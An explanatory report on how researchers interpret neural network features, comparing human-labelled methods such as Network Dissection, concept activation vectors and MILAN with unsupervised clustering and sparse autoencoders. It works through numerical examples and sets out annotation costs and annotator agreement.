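# Finding out what neural network features mean, with human labels and with unsupervised clustering

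## What it means to interpret a feature, and where human labels come in

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and nobody writes down what any single weight is for. Interpretability studies what a trained network has learned, and much of the work involves figuring out what in the input the numbers inside the network stand for.

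For a long time, interpreting a feature took patient manual work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons in language networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Other methods need people to label a large set of inputs first. In clustering, an algorithm groups the network's internal numbers by similarity, without labels, and someone names the groups afterwards. Whether this removes the manual work or only postpones it depends on what the work consists of, which is easier to see by following one input through a network.

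### From an input to a point in space

Suppose a network that recognises objects in photographs has a layer with three units somewhere in its middle. (Real layers have hundreds or thousands.) A unit is one coordinate of a layer, such as a neuron or, in image networks, a convolutional channel, which applies the same small filter all over the picture. In the simplest case a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A photograph of a table lamp goes in, and the three units produce 2.0, 0.1 and 1.5. Those numbers are the layer's activation for that photograph. Here are made-up activations for four photographs:

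| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lamp | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Desk lamp | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Horse | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Bridge | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Each photograph's three activations are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional activation space. The distance between the two lamps is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3, while the table lamp and the horse are about 2.5 apart. A layer with 150 units gives points in 150 dimensions, and the same distance formula applies.

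Nothing in the table has a meaning attached. People may well have labelled the training photographs "lamp" or "horse", but those labels applied to the network's final output, and training never tied a word to unit 2. If an engineer swapped units 1 and 2, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network would give exactly the same answers.

In the table, unit 2 is high for a horse and a bridge, and unit 3 is high for lamps and a horse. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) describes them as the typical case. Unit 1 is high only for lamps, so it could be a lamp unit, but it may look that way because the table has just four rows.

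A combination of units can pick out an input that no single unit does. The sum of units 2 and 3, for example, is 3.5 for the horse and less than 2 for everything else. A fixed combination like this is a direction in activation space. A region is the part of that space inside a boundary, such as one drawn around the two lamps. Researchers use "feature" for several of these things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, the learned elements of sparse autoencoders and the parts of circuits, and attributes the inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. To compare labelling with clustering, this report uses "feature" to mean a unit, a direction or a region of activation space to which people may give a meaning. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "lamp" or "plural noun". Interpreting a feature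 means matching it to a concept, with some evidence for the match.

### Why similar inputs lie close together

In the simple case, the later layers of a network receive only the activation and no other information about the input. If two lamp photographs should get the same answer, the later layers have to turn both activations into that answer, which is easier when the activations are similar. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, note that networks are known to group inputs of the same category together in the last layer, where a simple linear step has to separate the categories. This is a tendency, and in earlier layers two photographs may have similar activations because they share a colour or a background.

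The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1990) gave an early demonstration with words. He wrote a program that filled in templates, such as a human noun followed by an eating verb and a food noun, to produce 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. He coded each word as 31 bits with a single bit set to 1, so the code for "woman" was no more like the code for "girl" than the code for "smash". A network with 150 hidden units (units between input and output) received the 27,354 words in sequence, one at a time, and learned to predict the next one. At each step it also received the previous activations of its hidden units, as a memory of the sentence so far.

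After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the weights, ran the words through once more and saved every hidden activation. He averaged the activations for each word and applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by grouping similar items on low branches and joining similar branches higher up. The tree had one large branch of verbs and another of nouns. The verbs split by whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. Elman had never given the network any of these categories. Words that occur in similar places and tend to be followed by similar words had ended up with similar activations.

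Elman built the categories into the data by writing the templates with 13 classes of nouns and verbs, and he also added labels such as "VERBS" and "ANIMATES" to the branches of the tree. As he pointed out, the network has no access to what the categories are about. Tony Plate warned him that nouns tend to follow the same kinds of words, so averaging over contexts could make their activations look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman then clustered all the individual activations without averaging and reported the same tree, with no occurrence of a word in another word's branch. This answers part of the objection, but repeating the same steps on a network with random weights would be a more direct control.

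Another of Elman's experiments strengthens Plate's point, perhaps more than Elman intended. Elman invented a word, "zog", gave it a code the network had never received, and substituted it for "man" in a new set of sentences. With the weights still frozen, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. But training had never adjusted the weights leading out of the bit for "zog", so its position must have depended heavily on the words before it. Closeness in activation space can reflect an input's context as much as the input itself, which matters when naming a cluster.

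Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, also applied the technique to the same kind of network, which Elman had introduced in 1988. They trained one on strings from an artificial grammar and clustered its hidden activations. They found that the activations carried information about the whole path through the string so far when that information helped to predict the next element.

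### Four points at which people supply information

Elman built his tree without labels, but he needed considerable knowledge of English to interpret it. Asking only whether a method used human labels is therefore too coarse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can break a network into parts, describe the parts and test the descriptions, or they can start with a list of concepts and look for parts that match them. Human information can enter this process at four points.

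Labels for construction are those needed to produce a feature description at all. The standard case is the concept activation vector, which Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar describe in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022). Someone picks a concept, say "striped", and collects examples that show it and examples that do not. The network turns each example *x* into an activation *a*(*x*). An algorithm then fits a direction *c* and a constant *b* so that *a*(*x*) · *c* + *b* separates the two sets as well as possible, and *c* becomes the direction for "striped". Fel and colleagues consider the human effort of assembling such example sets a significant drawback of the method. Network Dissection, which matches single units to concepts, also depends on labels. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) explains that Network Dissection needs a curated probe dataset, which is a set of concept-labeled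 inputs to run through the trained network in order to interpret it.

Suppose instead that an algorithm has found a thousand features without labels and somebody wants the one for "lamp". Labels can then be used for selection, since a modest number of labelled photographs will show which feature responds most reliably to lamps. However, some feature will always be the best match, even if it is a poor one. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, also use labels at this stage, to test whether a small subset of the directions found without labels can rebuild directions fitted to human-labelled concepts. If no small subset can, they argue, there is reason to doubt the whole label-free decomposition.

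Labels for naming are descriptions that people or language models give to existing clusters. Elman's branch names are an example. Naming can take far fewer labels than construction, since fifty clusters need only fifty names even if they contain many thousands of inputs. How hard the naming is depends on the material. Rocchi and colleagues write that one can often link a feature directly to words in language models, whereas human annotation remains the standard way to give a feature meaning in vision.

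People may also rate whether a finished cluster is coherent or whether its name fits. These human checks are easy to overlook because they come after the method has finished. For example, in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used no labelled concept data to turn a network into one whose hidden units correspond to concepts, but they ran a large user study to test whether people could interpret the result.

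In the literature, "label-free" usually means that nobody had to label inputs to build the method. It seldom means that the method used no human input at all. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applies the term to CLIP-Dissect, a method for naming neurons, and explains that it requires no image annotations. CLIP-Dissect still needs a list of candidate concepts, and it relies on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures to text from captions written mostly by people.

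Sometimes a model, rather than a person, produces the labels used for construction. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this for a medical imaging dataset that came without concepts. GPT-4o proposed candidate concepts, and a filter removed any that were longer than 50 characters, too similar to one another or to the diagnosis, or not a good match for any training image. A medical version of CLIP then scored every image against every remaining concept, and a clustering step split the scores into "present" and "absent". This gave every image a full set of concept labels without annotation by a radiologist, but the accuracy of those labels depends on the two models.

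### K-means on six points

K-means is the simplest widely used clustering algorithm. It represents each group by its centroid, the mean of the activations in the group, and it tries to make the sum of squared distances from activations to their centroids small:

J = Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

where aᵢ is the i-th activation, c(i) is the group it belongs to and μ is that group's centroid. Take a layer with two units and six activations: A (0, 0), B (3, 0), C (0, 3), D (8, 8), E (8, 11) and F (11, 8).

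1. Choose the number of groups, k, and a starting centroid for each. Let k be 2, and start badly on purpose, with one centroid on A and the other on B.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centroid. A and C go to the first. B, D, E and F go to the second, because all four are nearer to B than to A.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of its group. The centroids are now (0, 1.5) and (7.5, 6.75), and J is 104.25.
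4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group. B is now 3.4 from the first centroid and 8.1 from the second, so it joins A and C. The centroids move to (1, 1) and (9, 9), J drops to 24, and nothing changes after that.

The algorithm recovered from a poor start here, but it can also stop at a grouping that is not the best available. A person set the number of groups, k, to 2. With k at 3, the algorithm would have divided the same six points into three groups. Choosing k is a human decision that affects every later name, although it is not a label.

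K-means also makes hard assignments, placing each activation in exactly one cluster. A photograph of a lamp next to a horse has to go with the lamps, with the horses or into some third group. Fel and colleagues regard this as the method's main limitation. When they replaced each activation in the image classifier ResNet50 with its cluster's centroid, the relative error was 0.66, compared with 0.54 for principal component analysis, which builds each activation out of several directions. However, the k-means centroids changed far less when they reran the method on different subsets of the data.

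A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, each with its own strength, instead of putting it into one group. The lamp next to the horse could come out as 1.2 times one direction plus 0.9 times another. The SAE is a small network with two parts. An encoder computes the strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies the directions by these strengths and adds up the results. Training uses no labels and rewards the SAE for rebuilding the original activation from few directions. The SAE can learn more directions than the layer has units, which is useful if, as some researchers suspect, networks represent more concepts than they have units. The rebuilt activation is only approximate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites an experiment in which researchers put the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million directions into OpenAI's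 GPT-4, and its performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the directions can also differ a great deal when training starts from a different random seed. The SAE labels its directions only by number, so somebody still has to find out what each one responds to.

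## Matching features to inputs that people have labelled

The most direct way to find out what a unit or a sparse autoencoder direction responds to is to collect the inputs that activate it most and have people look at them.

### Describing a unit's top images

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two convolutional networks (CNNs) of the same design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, into 1,000 object categories. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The researchers ran about 200,000 images through both networks and kept the images that activated each unit most strongly.

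A unit that activates on a photograph of a bedroom might be responding to the bed, the lamp or the wallpaper. Zhou and colleagues therefore covered a patch of the picture 11 pixels square and recorded how much the activation changed, repeating this at about 5,000 positions per picture. They used the results to estimate how large an area each unit responds to, and used that estimate to cut the relevant region out of each photograph.

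Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at a unit's top 60 regions. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The task also included three images that the unit responded to very weakly, and workers could submit their answers only after marking those three as misfits.

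A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. If a worker writes "lamp" and marks 12 of the 60 images as misfits, the precision is 80%. Zhou and colleagues analysed only units with precision above 75%, which were around 60% of the units in each layer. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. The last convolutional layer of the scene network has 256 units. Of these, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with a different type of lamp for each of the six. The network was trained only with scene labels, so it had no labels for lamps.

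To find out why units responded to these objects and not others, the researchers took 8,220 photographs in which people had already outlined and named every object, and matched the workers' phrases to those names by hand. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in the photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a scene.

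Sixty images out of 200,000, or 0.03% of the data, are a narrow basis for describing a unit. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object that top images come from the extreme end of a unit's range and may not represent its general behaviour. A unit whose 60 strongest images all contain lamps could respond almost as strongly to thousands of images without lamps. People also have to repeat the labelling when a network is retrained, because unit 13 of the new network has no particular connection to unit 13 of the old one.

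### Training a model to write the descriptions

One way around this is to collect a large set of descriptions once and train a model on them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced such a model, MILAN, and its training data, MILANNOTATIONS. The dataset covers about 20,000 units in seven networks, including image classifiers and image generators. Three people described each unit, giving about 60,000 descriptions. Each person looked at the 15 images that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised them in one sentence. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents, so the whole dataset took roughly 500 hours and cost $4,800 in wages.

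For a new unit, MILAN starts from the same kind of material, the 15 top images and their active regions, written E. A captioning model trained on the human descriptions estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for those regions. A second model, trained on the text alone, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit at all. MILAN outputs the candidate with the highest value of

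log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term lowers the scores of stock phrases. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.08 for units in general, while "splashes of water" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −1.80 and "splashes of water" scores −1.14, so the more specific phrase scores higher even though people would write it slightly less often for these regions.

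When the researchers trained MILAN on six of the networks and tested it on the seventh, its descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity to the human ones on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts. For the same networks, the human descriptions of a single unit scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against one another. MILAN is unlikely to be better than people at describing units, since it was trained on people's descriptions. The two figures may treat the three human descriptions differently, which could explain part of the gap, but brevity probably contributes too, because a short, vague phrase is fairly similar to any description. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words against 4.5 for the human ones, and used about 1,000 different words against 4,600. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that the most generic description possible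 scored best against MILANNOTATIONS, and concludes that the dataset is too noisy for judging descriptions.

A better test is whether the descriptions help to change what a network does. The MILAN researchers trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct category written in the corner, and then tested it on photographs with a random category written there. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on photographs without misleading text. MILAN gave descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter" to 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. The researchers ranked these units by importance and deleted 13 of them, which raised accuracy by 4.9 points. When they ranked all the units the same way, ignoring the descriptions, the gain was less than one point. They used the misleading photographs to decide when to stop deleting. Without those photographs, the gain from using the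 descriptions was 3.1 points. Even if many of the descriptions were vague, they evidently helped the researchers find units that affected the network's answers.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reversed the order of work by having people label a set of images first, without reference to any network. A program then compares every unit with every label, and the same labels can be reused for any number of networks.

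The labelled set is called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing datasets: ADE for scenes, objects and parts; Pascal-Context for objects; Pascal-Part for parts; OpenSurfaces for materials; and the Describable Textures Dataset. People marked which pixels belong to each object, part or material. Textures and scenes have one label for the whole image, and a program assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped any label with fewer than ten images.

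Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give the total as 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. The categories in their table add up to 1,376 (468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours), and the paper does not explain the difference.

A convolutional unit computes a number at each position of a coarse grid laid over the image. These numbers form the unit's activation map. Network Dissection works as follows for each unit.

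1. Run every Broden image through the network and save the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, over all positions in all images. In symbols, P(a > T) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels form the unit's mask, M.
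5. Compare M with L, the pixels that carry the concept's label, using the intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Here |·| is the number of pixels, and the sums run over images. The unit counts as a detector for the concept if the IoU is greater than 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the unit is labelled with the one that has the highest IoU.

If a unit's mask covers 500 pixels, the concept "lamp" covers 1,500, and the two overlap on 200, their union is 500 + 1,500 − 200 = 1,800 pixels and the IoU is 200/1,800 = 0.11. This is well above the cut-off and a good match by the method's standards, although 60% of the mask lies outside any lamp and the mask misses 87% of the lamp pixels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) presents a unit with an IoU of 0.09 as an airplane detector.

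With the same two areas, an overlap of 77 pixels would be just enough to pass. If the mask is 0.5% of all pixels, there are 100,000 pixels in total and lamps cover 1.5% of them. A mask placed at random would then share about 7.5 pixels with lamps, roughly a tenth of what the cut-off requires. So a unit that passes does have something to do with lamps, though it may have as much to do with other things.

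The choice of T has a less obvious consequence. Suppose the sums ran over the whole of Broden. The mask would then cover about 0.5% of all pixels, and the overlap could not be larger than the mask. The union could not be smaller than the concept. For a concept that covers a share p of the pixels, this gives

IoU ≤ 0.005 / p

A score above 0.04 requires p to be less than 0.005/0.04 = 0.125, so no unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, even if the unit's whole mask lies inside the concept.

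In practice, Bau and colleagues sum only over images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept. For a material, that means only images with material labels. If the unit is especially active in those images, its mask might cover 2% of their pixels, and the unit could then pass as a detector for a concept that covers up to half of them. This doesn't help with colours, because every pixel in Broden has a colour label. The sums for a colour therefore run over the whole dataset, and the limit applies almost exactly (interpolation changes the size of the mask a little). The pixels are divided among eleven colours, so the average colour covers 9.1% of them, which limits its IoU to 0.055. Even a perfect detector would barely pass for an average colour and would fail for a very common one.

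### How well the labels fit, and why single units matter

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human descriptions. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on the 205 scene categories. Zhou, Bau and colleagues explain that three raters had described each unit for the 2014 study. The researchers kept the most common description or, if the raters disagreed, the one its writer was most confident about. Other raters then confirmed or rejected that description, and the check included only units whose description they confirmed. New raters looked at 15 top images for each of these units and voted on whether a phrase described most of the images. They did not know whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase.

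| Layer | Units with a confirmed human description | Human phrase rated descriptive | Network Dissection label rated descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program came closest to people in the last layer and did worst in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result in conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the units there. The ceiling on colour scores may also contribute, because a unit that responds to a common colour can easily get a higher IoU for some rarer concept. The program also did poorly on texture units in conv5. Raters accepted only 39% of its labels for these units, compared with 75% of its labels for object units and 96% of the human phrases for the same texture units.

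In some disagreements, both descriptions are reasonable. The program labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". If Broden lacks the right word, the program picks a similar concept or finds no match. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a unit can match something understandable and still score badly.

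All of this assumes that single units are the right things to label. An earlier study had found no difference in interpretability between individual units and random combinations of them. If that were true, labelling unit 13 would be no more informative than labelling a random combination of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the activation space of the 256 units in conv5, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, so if the next layer begins by undoing it, the network produces exactly the same outputs as before.

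After the full rotation, the number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell substantially in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene network, which reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. The rotated activations were therefore about as useful to the network, but much harder for people to label.

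This is good evidence that training tends to line concepts up with units. It does not show that a unit is the best match for a concept, because the units were compared only with random directions, and a direction chosen to fit the concept might do better than any unit. Rotating the activations leaves every distance between them unchanged, so k-means would find the same groups before and after the rotation, provided the starting centroids are rotated too. Whether concepts line up with units therefore makes no difference to the clustering.

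Later versions of Network Dissection need less labelling by hand. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* compared MILAN with one that takes its masks from several segmentation models, networks that divide a picture into named regions. People no longer have to outline objects in the probe images, only in the images used to train the segmentation models. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a larger scene classifier, VGG-16, and found that the layer's 512 units matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

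### Fitting a direction to labelled examples

If no unit matches a concept well, researchers can look for a direction that does. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, described earlier, to do this. It needs much less labelling than Broden because nobody has to outline anything. Someone collects pictures of the concept, and random pictures serve as the examples without it. In one experiment, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

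Having a direction for "striped" does not show that stripes affect the network's answers. Kim and colleagues test this with a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". For a photograph of a zebra, they calculate how the network's score for "zebra" would change if its activation moved a tiny distance in the striped direction. This is the directional derivative

S = ∇h · v

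where v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises with each unit's activation. In a layer with three units, let v be (0.8, 0, 0.6) and ∇h be (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). Then S = 0.4 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.46, which is positive, so a slightly more "striped" activation would get a higher zebra score.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8. Calculating it requires a second kind of label, for which photographs show zebras, but the network's training data usually includes this. The score ignores the size of S, so a concept that raises the network's zebra output by a trivial amount for every photograph gets a 1.0, the same as a concept that raises it a great deal.

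The fit will produce a direction for any two sets of pictures, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat it, typically 500 times, with different random pictures as the comparison set, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. In every layer that passed, "striped" ranked as the most important of the textures they compared.

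They also tested TCAV where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without words showed how much each relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer, and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

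A concept vector captures whatever its examples have in common, which may not be the concept that the person who chose them had in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits. A high TCAV score for "CEO" might well reflect the model's sensitivity to suits.

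Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV can show that a concept is related to an answer, but not that the labelled concepts are enough to explain it. The most important concept may be missing from the list. Their completeness score measures how much of the network's accuracy one can recover from the concept scores alone, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is full recovery. In their example, a network answers "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are switched on. Completeness is 1 with a concept for every input, but drops to 0 if a single concept is removed, because the answer always depends on the missing input. When the score is low, they advise labelling more concepts, but the score doesn't identify which ones to add.

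### Linear probes

A linear probe uses much the same fit, but to measure how well a layer's activations predict the correct category. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer, without altering the network. They used the categories the network had already been trained on, so they needed no new labels. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

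A probe can also predict other properties, but the researcher has to choose each property in advance and build a labelled dataset for it. *LPASS* (2025) describes probes placed after each layer of a language model to predict something simple, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. A program can produce those labels by counting the lines, but whether a sentence is sarcastic is harder to label automatically.

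A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio ran probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. The digits were different enough that random mixtures of pixels made them easier to separate, so the probes' success was not evidence that the network had learned anything. Claims about the effect of training therefore require comparing the trained network with an untrained one. Even then, a probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, and the network may not use that property. TCAV tries to test whether it does by nudging the activation and looking at the output.

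### Replacing labelled images with a word list

Network Dissection needs labelled pixels, and concept vectors need a set of examples for every concept. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can score how well any image fits any word, so it removes the need for both labelled probe images and example sets.

CLIP-Dissect records a unit's activation on each image in an unlabelled set. CLIP scores the same images against every word on a list, and the unit gets the word whose scores best match its activations, according to a softened form of MILAN's criterion. A related method, FALCON, compares captions with the images that most activate a unit. Kopf and colleagues note that it covers only a predetermined set of units. Adding a concept to either method requires a new word or caption, whereas Broden requires at least ten labelled images. But CLIP-Dissect still cannot choose a concept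 missing from its word list, and every label now depends on how accurately CLIP matches the word to images.

Labels are harder to check than to produce, because only the units in a network's output layer come with a correct answer. The CLIP-Dissect paper compares its method's labels with the known categories of those units. Kopf and colleagues devised a test for the other units. They give a unit's description to an image generator, run the generated pictures through the network, and see whether the unit responds to them more strongly than to ordinary photographs of random things. Their main score is the share of pairs of one generated picture and one photograph in which the generated picture activates the unit more. For output units of the image classifier ResNet18, the score averaged 0.98 with the correct category name and 0.47 with a random one, so the test can distinguish right descriptions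 from wrong ones, at least where the correct answer is known.

When Kopf and colleagues applied the test to existing description methods, they found that the methods differed greatly in quality and generally described lower layers less accurately than higher ones. Bau and colleagues had found the same decline toward the early layers with human raters, so it is less likely to be an artifact of how either group measured it. However, a weakness in CLIP could affect both the labels and the test, because Kopf and colleagues chose their image generator and its prompt using CLIP to measure how similar the generated pictures were to real ones.

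## What the labels cost and how they bias the answer

Many of Broden's labels come from ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 photographs in which one person outlined and named everything visible. If explaining a network requires concepts that nobody has labelled yet, someone has to do more of this work.

### Hours and payments

The best records of labelling time come from datasets for training vision systems. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes 5,000 street photographs in which annotators outlined nearly everything. Each photograph took more than 1.5 hours on average, including quality control, for a total of more than 7,500 hours. The annotators outlined another 20,000 photographs roughly, in less than 7 minutes each.

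*Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced a large collection of everyday scenes, counts by object instead and reports over 22 worker hours per 1,000 outlines. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) puts the total time for one COCO object at about two minutes: 28.8 seconds to identify the category, 14.4 to mark where the object is and 79.2 to outline it.

Labels without outlines are much cheaper. For *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), 662 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 82,783 COCO photographs by placing icons to mark the kinds of object they found. A task of 20 photographs paid $2 and took a median of 12.1 minutes, so each photograph took about 36 seconds and cost 10 cents. The workers received $8,280 in total, about $9.92 an hour, and Amazon charged another $1,656. The researchers rejected 365 tasks for poor or incomplete work and posted them again.

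Published labeling times give a rough idea of how long it would take to label a probe dataset from scratch. *KITTI-360* (Liao, Xie and Geiger, 2021) cites 1.5 hours as the time to label one Cityscapes image to pixel accuracy. At that rate, the 19,733 ADE20K photographs in one of the experiments described below would take about 29,600 hours, or almost 15 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. This is an illustration, not the time ADE20K actually took. ADE20K has an average of 19.5 objects per photograph, and at COCO's rate of 122.4 seconds per object, labeling them would take about 13,000 hours. That lower figure leaves out the parts of objects, which ADE20K also labels.

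Some kinds of data can be labeled faster. Liao and colleagues had annotators place boxes around objects in a three-dimensional laser scan of a street, and a program transferred the labels to every video frame in which the objects appear. Labeling about 240 frames took three hours, or 0.75 minutes per frame. This works because a parked car appears in many frames and a laser scanner has recorded its position, neither of which is true for a collection of unrelated photographs.

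Even adding one concept to an existing collection can be expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid $0.004 for each judgement of whether a photograph shows a given concept. Three judgements on each of the 50,000 photographs in their probe dataset would have cost $600 for a single concept. They cut the cost to $0.72 by collecting two judgements on each of 90 photographs. They were more likely to pick photographs that activate the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, another model trained to match images with text, rates as likely to show the concept. They then corrected for this by giving less weight to the photographs that were more likely to be picked. The judgements are enough to check whether a description fits a neuron, but they don't produce a labelled dataset that others can reuse.

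### How far annotators agree

In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) asked their annotator to label 61 photographs again after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. Differently drawn outlines accounted for 5.7% of pixels, different names for 6.0%, and objects labelled only once for 5.9%. The medians were 4.8%, 0.3% and 2.6%, so a few photographs produced most of the naming differences. In one, the annotator labelled the same area "snow" one time and "ground" the other.

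The researchers also gave 20 photographs to two outside annotators, both of whom had labelled images before. Their labels differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of pixels, mostly because they left objects out. For the annotator closer to the expert, missing objects accounted for 35.8% of pixels, different names for 14.9% and different outlines for 7.9%. The outside annotators marked an average of 16 segments per photograph, compared with the expert's 29. The test was small, but it suggests that another annotator would have produced a noticeably different ADE20K.

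Annotators agree much more when they choose from a short list. Cordts and colleagues had two different people label each of 30 Cityscapes photographs, and after quality control 96% of the pixels had the same label in both sets. Those annotators chose from 30 classes, while ADE20K's annotator added names as new things turned up and ended with 3,169. Street photographs may also be easier to agree on, since roads and buildings fill much of the picture and are easy to name.

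Missing labels can change the results of Network Dissection. Suppose a unit's mask covers 500 pixels, the lamps cover 1,500 and the two overlap on 96. The IoU is 96/1,904 = 0.050, which is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. If the annotator had missed half of the lamps at random, the labelled area would be about 750 pixels and the overlap about 48. The IoU would then be about 48/1,202 = 0.0399, and the same unit would no longer count.

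Wrong labels do more damage when a concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that the workers in their crowd study gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 out of 50,000 photographs, a single worker with this error rate would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. A majority vote of three workers would still leave about 2,300 false positives if their errors were independent.

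Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the answers using Bayes' rule. If 1% of photographs show the concept and two workers both answer yes, the probability that it is there is

0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31

The preferred version replaces the 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph. It reached the same accuracy at around a fifth of the cost, but its labels depend on SigLIP as well as the workers.

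### When the right concept is not on the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection can go wrong when Broden lacks the right label. No list of labels is likely to be complete. ADE20K's annotator could invent new names, and after labelling more than 20,000 photographs was still finding a new kind of object about once every 300 segments.

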